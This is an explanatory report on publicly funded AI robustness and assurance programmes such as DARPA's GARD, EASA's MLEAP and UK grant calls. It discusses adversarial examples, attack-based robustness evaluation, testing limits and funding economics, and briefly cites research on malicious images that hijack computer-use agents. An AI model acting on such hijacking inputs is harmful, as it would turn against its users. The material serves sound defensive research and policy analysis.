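# Government-funded programmes for AI robustness and safety assurance in critical sectors

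## What robustness, assurance and durability mean

Governments fund research and test facilities to find out whether people can rely on AI systems in critical sectors, where a failure could endanger lives or cut off essential services. Each government draws up its own list of these sectors, but the usual examples are aviation, health care, energy, transport, finance and defence.

Two programmes give an idea of the range. Through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded defences against people who try to fool machine-learning systems, along with a testbed for attacking those defences. In Europe, the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, started MLEAP, a project funded from the EU's research budget, to find ways of approving machine learning for safety-related uses in aviation. Other programmes take the form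 of open grant calls, industrial consortia or permanent laboratories. For all of them, it matters whether a method still works, and whether anyone still uses it, after the funding ends.

### Robustness to attack and to distribution shift

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing when its inputs change by chance or an attacker alters them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. Since the early 2010s researchers have known that small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

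A claim of robustness to attack means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why each part matters. The attacker may want any error, or only a particular one, such as having a malicious program classified as harmless. Following a principle from cryptography, they assume that the attacker understands the defence completely, because a defence that works only while it stays secret will not work for long. The threat model must also limit what the attacker may change. An attacker free to repaint a whole picture could turn a cat into a dog, and the model would then be right to change its answer. A common limit for small images is a change of at most 8 in any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

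With the limit fixed, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the worst alteration allowed. For N test inputs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, a model f, and a set Δ of permitted alterations δ:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The formula takes the minimum over all permitted alterations, so an input scores 0 if any one of them makes the model answer wrongly. Leaving the input unchanged also counts as a permitted alteration, so robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered inputs, which researchers call clean accuracy.

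Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a car trained in a dry climate drives in snow. Nobody chooses these changes to make the model fail, so researchers usually score robustness to them as an average. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, measures accuracy on images with common corruptions, which mimic natural changes, and averages it over the types of corruption and their severity.

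Whether a test scores the average or the worst case makes a large difference to the result. Suppose a test uses ten versions of each picture, each with a different type of corruption, and a model fails on every foggy version but gets the other nine right. Its average score is 90%, but it would score zero if a picture counted only when the model got all ten versions right. An operator whose site is often foggy should care more about the second figure.

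Artificial corruptions also cover only a small part of distribution shift. A blur filter, for example, cannot reproduce a change in the patient population. EASA accordingly divided MLEAP's technical work into separate tasks on whether the data are complete and representative, whether performance generalises beyond the training data, and whether the model is robust and stable, since good results on one do not guarantee good results on the others.

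### A worked example

Suppose a model correctly labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images, and 400 of the same images under the strongest attack the tester tried. Its clean accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

The figure is "at most" 40% because the attack's failure to find a harmful alteration on 400 images does not prove that none exists. Testers cannot check every permitted alteration for models of realistic size, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is generally intractable, even for networks with a single layer. If a better attack succeeds on another 60 images, the upper bound falls to 34%, although the model has not changed.

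An attack that is weaker overall can still lower the bound. If one attack leaves 400 images correctly classified and a second leaves 500, the second may still succeed on some of the 400 that resisted the first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends scoring each image against whichever attack works best on it. AutoAttack, the standard test in RobustBench, applies this idea by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

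A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a verification tool proves, for 250 of the 1,000 images, that no permitted alteration changes the model's correct answer. Robust accuracy then lies between 25% and the attack-based upper bound of 40%. It is unknown whether the model is robust on the 150 images in between. Croce and colleagues publish only the attack-based bound, because proof-based bounds are often far below the true figure, especially for models that were not trained to be verifiable.

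Attack-based bounds can be badly wrong too. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with established ones and found that each established attack sometimes gave a robust accuracy at least 50.4% higher than the new one did. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and re-tested more than 50 models from 35 published defences with it. According to Croce and colleagues, robust accuracy was lower than originally published in almost every case. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the name of the attack and preferably the date.

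Robust accuracy remains modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 defended models, dating from 2018 to 2024, that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, under the 8-step limit. On average, they reach 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under the standard attack.

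Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of these pictures right, while the most robust model makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on them. Part of that gap comes from differences in the two models' designs, but the 41 defended models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended model of the same architecture still lost an average of 7.92 percentage points of accuracy.

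### Why testing alone is expensive

Attacks search for inputs that make a system fail, while ordinary testing samples inputs and counts how often the system fails. Sampling works poorly when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, so they will almost certainly be unable to tell it from a system that never fails.

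A simple rule shows how much testing a given claim needs. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To derive this, suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, so the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

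To show that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, a tester needs about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. The table applies the rule to four targets.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running without pause | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
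| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The same arithmetic applies to road vehicles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million failure-free miles, which is three divided by that rate. The study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

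Showing by testing that a life-critical system is reliable enough was already a problem before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

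They also considered avoiding the wait by repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

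Another way to make software more reliable is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson, two software researchers, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is little reason to expect neural networks trained on the same data to fail more independently.

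Some systems can be tested much faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing for a target that would take a flight-control computer more than a million years. A slow advisory tool may therefore be testable where an autopilot is not. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper and found its message still valid, but accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The results of such tests still depend on how accurate the simulator is and how reliably correct answers are identified. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading of their work as setting a fixed numerical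 limit.

The assumptions behind 3/n are especially doubtful for AI systems. The trials must be independent and resemble real use, and the system must stay the same throughout. Hours driven in sunshine are weak evidence of how a car will perform in snow. A developer who retrains the model after 20 million failure-free hours has a new system, and needs a specific argument for counting any of the old hours.

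### Assurance, and how it differs from robustness

Assurance means giving people who must rely on a system justified grounds for confidence in it. Test results usually provide only part of those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini treat an assurance claim as having two parts, what someone claims about the system and how much confidence the evidence justifies. For the same evidence, a stronger claim warrants less confidence, so raising confidence without weakening the claim takes more evidence. A claim of fewer than one failure in ten million hours needs about 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and about 46 million at 99%.

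An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so the case starts with an explicit claim.

**Example – an assurance case for an inspection tool**

An airline wants a vision model to look for cracks in engine blades. The developer claims that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cracks longer than two millimetres when used with the approved camera in hangar lighting. The developer tests the model on 3,000 blades with known cracks, and it misses none. By the 3/n rule, this result supports the claim at 95% confidence.

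To finish the case, the developer must also show that the 3,000 blades resemble those in the airline's fleet, and that oil, glare and blur do not stop the model from detecting cracks. A robustness test helps show the second point. If the airline later changes the camera, the evidence no longer matches the claim, and someone has to revise the case.

A system can be robust and still be unsafe. Consider a camera system at a railway crossing that reports whether the track is clear. Its specification mentions only vehicles, so the people who labelled the test images marked a picture of a person lying on the rails as "clear". The model learned to give the same answer in rain and glare, and no attacker can change it. Measured against its labels, the system may have a robust accuracy close to 100%, but it will still send a train through when someone is lying on the rails. Butler and Finelli noted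 that conventional software, too, is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. An assurance case should therefore examine whether the specification itself is adequate, which a robustness test does not do.

Public funders often use the technology readiness level (TRL) to say where a project should start and finish. The scale runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in operation). At level 4 a technology works in a laboratory, so a grant that ends there leaves most of the work of field trials and approval to somebody else. The scale records how mature a method is at one point in time, and a method can reach a high level and still fall out of use a few years later.

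### Five tests of durability

A durable method, then, is an assurance method that passes the following five tests. They are working criteria, and have no official standing.

1. The method survives stronger attacks.
2. It transfers to new kinds of model.
3. Someone maintains its tools after the grant.
4. A standard, a regulator or a buyer adopts it.
5. Someone pays for its use.

The record on the first test is poor. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were soon shown to have evaluated them incorrectly or incompletely. The relevant attack is adaptive, meaning that someone designs it after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. It must also stay within the stated threat model, because a defence has not failed if it was never meant to stop that kind of attack. A method of measurement, unlike a defence, may survive by changing. Croce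 and colleagues, for example, undertook to replace AutoAttack if a better standard attack came along.

The formula for robust accuracy is hard to transfer from image classifiers to language models because it depends on a correct label and an agreed set of permitted alterations, and language models often have neither. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that any text might draw a harmful answer from a language model, so researchers almost never limit what the attacker may write. They add that "harmful" has no formal definition, and they regard even the small-alteration problem for images as largely unsolved. A programme that spent its whole budget on the image problem may have produced sound work that is of little use for the systems its sponsors now buy.

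The third test is whether a programme's products are maintained after release. DARPA lists four products that GARD researchers made available: a testbed, a software toolbox, a dataset and a collection of practice defences. Publishing them was necessary, but such software stops being useful if nobody adapts it to new models. Croce and colleagues describe earlier efforts that became outdated. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences of the time. RobustML, a website that collected robustness claims and outside attempts to refute them, relied on volunteers, who sent in too few evaluations to keep it current.

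Once a method is adopted, people other than its inventors use it. EASA used preliminary results from MLEAP in the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. But adoption is weak evidence that a method works. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system. A method can therefore pass the fourth test but fail the first, and its inclusion in a standard may keep it in use for years after a better attack has appeared.

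Payment comes last because a grant hides the cost of using a method. During the project, public money covers the computing time and the specialists. Afterwards a developer, a customer or a regulator has to pay for both, and may also have to accept a less accurate product. Bunzel suggests that a company might consider a loss of two percentage points of accuracy reasonable in return for protection against attack, while a loss of ten could make the model unusable. Even if the software is free, somebody still has to employ people who can run it and interpret the results.

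## The argument for public money, and the objections to it

If somebody has to pay for assurance once a grant ends, they could in principle pay from the start. A government that funds test methods therefore needs a reason to think developers and their customers will not pay for enough of them. The usual argument for funding has four premises: test methods also help a firm's competitors, buyers need evidence from someone other than the seller, much of the harm in critical sectors falls on third parties, and public money can produce methods that private money would not.

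### Test methods help competitors

Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, divides a typical industrial technology into four parts: basic science, the general concept, the products that firms build on it, and the technical tools that the whole industry uses. Tassey, an economist at NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, calls the shared tools infratechnologies. Test methods and reference data are examples, and industries often adopt such tools as standards. A firm can keep a product to itself, but its competitors also benefit from a shared test method, so no firm has much reason to pay for one alone.

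Suppose a robustness test for medical scanners costs £1 million to develop and would save each of ten manufacturers £300,000. Together they would save £3 million, but no single manufacturer would recover the cost of developing it alone. Negative results have the same problem, because a company that publishes the failure of a promising defence saves its rivals from trying it themselves but gains little itself.

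Some test methods may not need a subsidy. If one of the manufacturers were large enough to save £1.2 million, it would develop the test at its own expense, even though the other nine would gain £2.7 million between them. Tassey therefore warns that when society gains more from research than the innovator does, this does not automatically mean that too little is being invested.

Tassey (2008), in *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure*, reports that 19 NIST studies found benefits averaging 44 times the costs. NIST was assessing the kind of work it does itself, and the studies predate today's AI systems. A high ratio also doesn't show whether industry would have paid for the work without public money. The US semiconductor supply chain, for example, invested $12 billion in measurement between 1996 and 2006, for an estimated $51 billion in benefits.

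AI developers, too, already pay for testing. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, found that 225 of the 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the country are AI developers, while only 84 specialise in assurance. But a developer has good reason to test its own model and much less reason to build a test that lets customers compare it with a rival's, because others would share the benefit. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a market analysis commissioned by DSIT, lists such spillovers among four barriers to growth, along with unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market and a failure to coordinate. The premise is therefore convincing for shared methods but weak for a company's routine testing of its own product.

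### Evidence from someone other than the seller

In Tassey's example, a communications company that buys thousands of kilometres of optical fibre needs acceptance tests to tell whether the fibre meets its specification for signal loss and core diameter. Regulators depend on shared measurements as well. NIST supplies 29 reference materials for measuring sulphur in fossil fuels, which companies use to calibrate pollution-monitoring equipment. A NIST study valued the benefits at $441 million in 2002 dollars.

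In DSIT's focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants felt they could not trust assurance delivered only by a profit-motivated developer. The sample is small, but the worry has a practical basis, because a seller can choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Re-tests with AutoAttack showed that even academic researchers with nothing to sell have overestimated their own defences.

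Developers know their models far better than outsiders do. DSIT suggests this may be why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers. Outside assessors may receive only documents, because their customers fear exposing confidential information or have never recorded what the assessors need. An assessor with only documents cannot run a proper adaptive attack, and may pass a system that an informed attacker could easily break.

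Developers can give outsiders access without handing over the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluation. Public money can pay for an enclave, but a grant to an assessor does not oblige any developer to use one. The non-profit Partnership on AI recommends that policy recognise both internal and external assurance, which seems sensible because it combines developers' access with outsiders' independence.

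It is less clear that buyers will act on their need for independent evidence. techUK, a trade body with some members that sell assurance, describes growing demand for independent verification in defence, finance, health and other regulated sectors in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). But Pratt, in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, reports that organisations deploying AI are not engaging independent assurers, and that monitoring after deployment is the service they request least.

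### Harm to third parties

A patient or a pedestrian usually has no say in the contract between an AI developer and an operator. Suppose extra testing costs the operator £2 million and prevents £5 million of expected harm, of which the operator would bear only £1 million. Society would gain £3 million from the testing, but the operator would lose £1 million. DSIT argues more mildly that developers who assure their own systems may have a different appetite for risk from the people who use them, and so misjudge how much to invest in assurance. It also found that most customers for assurance mainly want to protect their reputation, which gives them little reason to prevent harm that nobody would trace back to them.

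An opponent of grants can accept all of this and conclude that the operator should pay for the harm. If the law made the operator liable for the full £5 million, the operator would buy the testing itself. A regulator could get the same result by requiring the test, and an insurer by charging more for untested systems. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) argues that compliance rules will create demand for assurance, much as emissions standards drove investment in climate technology. It cites Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, document incidents and secure them. Other kinds of assurance have become substantial businesses. UK government figures put the country's cyber-security industry at nearly £4 billion in 2019, with 43,000 full-time workers.

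This is a strong objection to permanent subsidies but a weaker one to funding test methods, because rules and insurance policies need tests that work. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, written from the viewpoint of an AI liability insurer, accepts that insurance can influence safety only as far as insurers can measure and price the risks they cover. When failures are rare, insurers have few past claims to learn from and testers need millions of failure-free hours. Liability is also limited because a small developer may be unable to pay for the damage from a major accident.

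Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways propose combining a three-year path to mandatory standards with £10 million in seed grants and £50 million in prizes and similar payments. Grants can pay to develop a method, while rules, insurers and buyers give people a reason to keep using it. A programme that develops a method nobody will require or buy is likely to fail the fifth test of durability.

### Additionality

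Public funding achieves something only if the work would not otherwise have happened at the same scale and speed. Economists call this additionality. Suppose a government pays £700,000 towards a firm's £1 million project. Without the grant, the firm would have spent £400,000 on a smaller version. Total spending rises by £600,000, so £100,000 of the grant has replaced private money. If the firm would have spent the whole £1 million itself, the grant has added nothing to the project.

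Tassey holds that a public role in industrial research succeeds only if its supporters can show, in theory and with evidence, that public research complements private research rather than replacing it. The theoretical case is that public money can change what kind of research takes place. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NIST argued in 1995 that tax incentives increase the research industry already does but are less effective at changing its composition. The UK government gave a similar reason for its planned Fundamental AI Research Lab. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026), the lab is to rethink how developers build AI tools instead of scaling up existing systems. Both are statements of intent from public bodies about their own programmes, and neither shows that firms would not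 have done the work without public money.

Funders often ask firms to share the cost. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery*, for example, pays up to 70% of the cost of first-phase projects worth £25,000 to £50,000. An applicant willing to pay the remaining 30% or more probably believes in the project. But cost sharing also favours projects that promise the applicant a private return, which are the most likely to go ahead without a grant. Firms will be least willing to contribute to methods that would mainly benefit their competitors, where the case for subsidy is strongest.

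Prizes shift the risk of failure to researchers, because the government pays nothing for failed attempts. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggest a £10 million prize for techniques that let an auditor confirm facts about a model without seeing private information. But the government might reward a company for work it was already doing. Teams without savings could not afford to enter, and a team that found a useful negative result would receive nothing.

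Additionality is hard to measure in small programmes. DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded over £500,000 to four teams for new ways of auditing AI systems for bias. An evaluator could compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but four are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The UK's plan for third-party assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites weak market incentives for investment as a reason to fund innovation in assurance. It lists quality, skills and access to information as the other problems to solve. It also forecasts that the assurance market's gross value added will grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption fall. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up.

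One objection is that a market forecast to grow eighteenfold should not need a subsidy. Part of the answer is that the forecast is highly uncertain. DSIT's study a year earlier put the 2035 market at £6.53 billion if recent growth continued, which implies growth of about 18.5% a year, compared with about 30.5% for the newer figure. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use a worldwide forecast by the investor Juniper Ventures, in which the market grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion by 2030, more than doubling each year on average.

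Sales are also weak evidence that assurance works. The £1.01 billion covers consulting and training as well as technical tools, and the 84 specialist firms account for only £0.36 billion of it. The UK government acknowledges that the quality of what firms sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

To improve the quality of assurance, officials considered certifying assurers, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms. They chose to start with certifying assurers. They thought that certifying processes now might imply a consensus that does not exist, and that too few standards were available for accreditation. A consortium launched in 2026 has a year to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurers need from their clients.

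The money comes through the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the government said would open for applications in spring 2026. Its most visible product so far is the Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national measurement institute. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract came out of the fund, only about £500,000 would remain for others, but neither the notice nor NPL's announcement states how much of the contract the fund covers. The OECD's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, names no recipients. NPL's invitation to an event on 10 November 2026, *Centre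 for AI Measurement official launch*, promises details of future funding opportunities.

One objection to these arrangements is that public money favours incumbents. DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium, and techUK leads its industry advisory group. If established organisations write the skills framework, they may define competence in a way that suits their own staff. In cyber security, many firms opted out of Common Criteria certification because it was slow and expensive.

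As a measurement institute, NPL has less reason than an AI company to design a test that favours a particular product. Competing firms also need a way to agree on common methods, and Frontier Economics recommends consortia for assurance. Much depends on whether outsiders can use and challenge the results. A newcomer may lose little if NPL publishes its methods, but could lose a lot if a qualification that incumbents designed became a condition of doing business.

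### Classifying the instruments

Governments can spend the same budget through instruments that differ widely in who defines the problem, who judges success, and who owns the result.

Applicants who define the problem may have ideas that officials would miss, but they may also choose problems that no regulator or buyer has. Researchers who judge their own success may be too generous. Ownership affects who can use a tool after the grant ends and whether anyone maintains it. A company may maintain a tool it can sell but keep it from competitors, while a published tool is open to everyone but may have nobody to maintain it. With shared facilities, access matters as much as ownership. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* supports datasets and automated laboratories that start-ups and researchers can use.

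The table shows typical arrangements, though the terms of a particular grant or contract can differ.

| Instrument | Who defines the problem | Who judges success | Who owns the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant call | Applicants, within the funder's theme | Expert reviewers, mostly before the award | The grant holder | Innovate UK's Frontier AI Discovery |
| Tender | The public buyer | The buyer, against the contract | The buyer, or the supplier under licence | EASA's MLEAP |
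| Phased research programme | The funding agency | The agency or its testers, after each phase | The researchers, with some rights for the government | DARPA's GARD |
| Consortium | Members and the funder | Members and the funder | Members, often jointly | The UK's AI Assurance Consortium |
| Co-funded facility | The funders, then users with systems to test | The funders and paying users | The operator owns the facility; users keep their results | UK government grants for shared laboratories |
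| Standing institute | The institute, within its public remit | The sponsoring ministry | The institute or the state | NPL, host of the Centre for AI Measurement |
| Mission | The government, as a national goal | The government and the public, by progress towards the goal | Depends on the instruments used | The UK mission to build "an NHS fit for the future" |

A mission starts with a change the government wants to see in the country and combines several instruments to bring it about. Suppose the goal is that, within six years, every hospital uses only diagnostic AI whose error rates an independent laboratory has measured. The government might fund researchers to develop the tests and a laboratory to run them, then require hospitals to buy only systems with test results. A research grant could end with a published method, but this mission would fail unless hospitals used it, so the government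 can plan for adoption and payment from the beginning.

Calling something a mission does not guarantee any of this. The Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK’s next wave* lists four "strategic missions" for applicants to the Frontier AI Discovery call, including secure AI for defence and national security, but these serve as topics for grant applications. Broad missions are also hard to evaluate, because many things besides AI affect whether a health service improves, and a mission that misses its main goal may still produce a useful test method.

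## Open grant calls: many small projects

A government that wants new assurance methods but doesn't know which ones will work can invite researchers to suggest them through an open grant call. The funder publishes a topic and terms, applicants propose projects, and reviewers choose among them before any work begins. Funders often spread the money over many small projects, hoping that a few will produce something worth scaling up. This works only if someone identifies those few and funds the next stage.

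Recent calls differ widely in the size of their grants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, while India's government chose five projects from more than 400 proposals. The EU plans to divide €21.2 million among four or five projects.

### How a call turns a policy aim into projects

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants began because AISI, whose main work is testing AI models, also wanted to know what could go wrong when hospitals, banks and other organisations adopt them. It calls this systemic safety, to distinguish it from the safety of the models themselves. The call opened in October 2024 with £4 million, the first phase of an £8.5 million fund, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

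The topic text turns such an aim into work that applicants can propose. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) asked for work on AI that people might plausibly deploy within two to five years, and showed less interest in highly advanced capabilities further away. Within that period the scope was very wide. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, lists the economy, critical national infrastructure, education, media, law and health. Applicants could study a weakness, collect data, or propose and test a remedy. AISI hoped that this breadth would bring in research groups it had overlooked, but it also allowed projects to qualify without producing a test that others could run.

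The project leader had to work for an eligible university, business, charity or public body in the UK, and each person could lead only one application. Foreign partners could receive up to 30% of the money, or £60,000 of a £200,000 grant. AISI asked for an approximate budget at first and required a detailed one only from applicants who reached the second stage, which saves a lot of work when most applicants will fail.

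AISI received more than 300 applications for its systemic safety grants, according to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and a panel of experts then assessed those for merit and likely impact. AISI chose the final 20, fewer than 7% of the applications.

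AISI also reserved the option to choose part of the shortlist at random. Suppose reviewers agree on the best 40 applications and the worst 200, but cannot reliably rank the 60 in between. The funder could fill the other 42 places by drawing lots among those 60, so that small differences in scoring do not decide who is shortlisted. This also gives unfamiliar applicants in the middle group a fairer chance.

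AISI kept the final decision, so it could choose a balanced set of projects and avoid funding the same idea repeatedly. However, under this arrangement the sponsor's preferences can override the judgement of outside reviewers.

After the award, researchers had to attend regular meetings, present work in progress and stay in contact with programme officers. They own what they produce, but they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings and release any software under an open-source licence. AISI's main criteria for the first phase were whether it identified promising directions for larger grants and built a shared understanding of the subject. Both are reasonable aims for seed funding, but the programme could meet them without producing any method that a hospital or a bank could use.

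### What the UK seed grants have produced

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. At least five titles refer to a critical sector:

- AEGIS, at the University of Edinburgh, is a guide for investment strategies that uses AI.
- CLIO, led by the company Newtons Tree, concerns the oversight of language models in clinics.
- SAFEHAZ, led by the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers AI in high-hazard environments.
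- A Coventry University team is studying the risks of using AI-generated data to develop autonomous vehicles.
- A University of Leeds team is studying cooperation among AI agents in telecommunications.

The rest cover subjects such as disinformation, judicial decisions and wearable devices. No title mentions energy, although the government named both energy and health care when it launched the call. SAFEHAZ may cover parts of the energy sector.

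The Leeds project has the fullest published results. *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a UK grant for work on the same subject, and all three of the project's leaders are among its authors. The paper examines what happens when several AI agents run a mobile network together. Customers can lose their connections even without an attack if, for example, one agent reserves radio spectrum based on local readings while another follows a plan made from different data.

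The researchers built a system of five agents, all using the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. A planner proposes solutions and a coordinator picks one. An allocator then outlines how to divide the network's resources, a coder turns the outline into a working program, and an analyser checks the result. Each agent can have one of two personas, which are instructions about its priorities and style, so there are 32 combinations. The team gave every combination the same five questions and repeated the exercise five times, and the agents could recall earlier attempts.

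The average analyser score, where higher is better, rose from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later runs. Successive versions of the coder's programs also became more alike, with the average distance between numerical representations of their text falling from 0.226 to 0.150.

It is harder to say whether the network became safer, because the measures give conflicting results. Coders told to write minimal code followed the allocator's outline most reliably, but they also appeared in the combinations with the lowest analyser scores and in those whose programs changed most between runs. One of the personas makes the analyser stricter, so a low score may partly reflect stricter scoring. The team worked in simulation, with questions written by a language model, and an operator would still need to know which of these scores predict dropped calls.

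The three project leaders published a follow-up with co-authors from Ericsson, Amazon's cloud business and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. In *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested 486 configurations on two network tasks, saving energy and balancing load. Changing a persona altered performance by between +13.9% and −14.3%. The worst result came from a planner instructed to think creatively, although the best combinations in the first paper included such planners. The two papers use different measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but an operator could not safely take a rule about personas from either one.

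The framework has better prospects than most prototypes because the researchers released their code and one co-author, Nezami, now works at the GSMA, a trade body. That connection may help the method reach network operators, but it doesn't show that any have adopted it.

Other results owe less to the grants. *MIP against Agent* (2025), on malicious images that hijack AI agents operating a computer, acknowledges an AISI grant to Adel Bibi, who co-leads an Oxford project on such agents. The paper appeared in March, only a month after the first grants were due to start, so the grant probably paid for little of the research. Counting every paper that acknowledges a grant would overstate what the funding added.

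HSE reports that it has examined, with support from AISI, how AI affects safety at sites where a major accident could happen. This research is probably SAFEHAZ, though HSE gives it a different title. HSE also plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, but does not say whether the research will inform it. As a regulator, HSE could apply its findings without having to persuade anyone else to adopt them. Results from CLIO and the Coventry project are hard to find, possibly because a paper can take longer to publish than a one-year grant lasts.

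AISI followed these grants with a £5 million Challenge Fund, which the government announced in March 2025 in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund offered universities and non-profits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so it could support 25 to 100 projects. According to AISI's *Grants*, AISI works more closely with applicants than in the earlier call. An AISI researcher helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and AISI then pays grant holders monthly in arrears as they report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small charity may struggle to pay wages before the grant arrives, so AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

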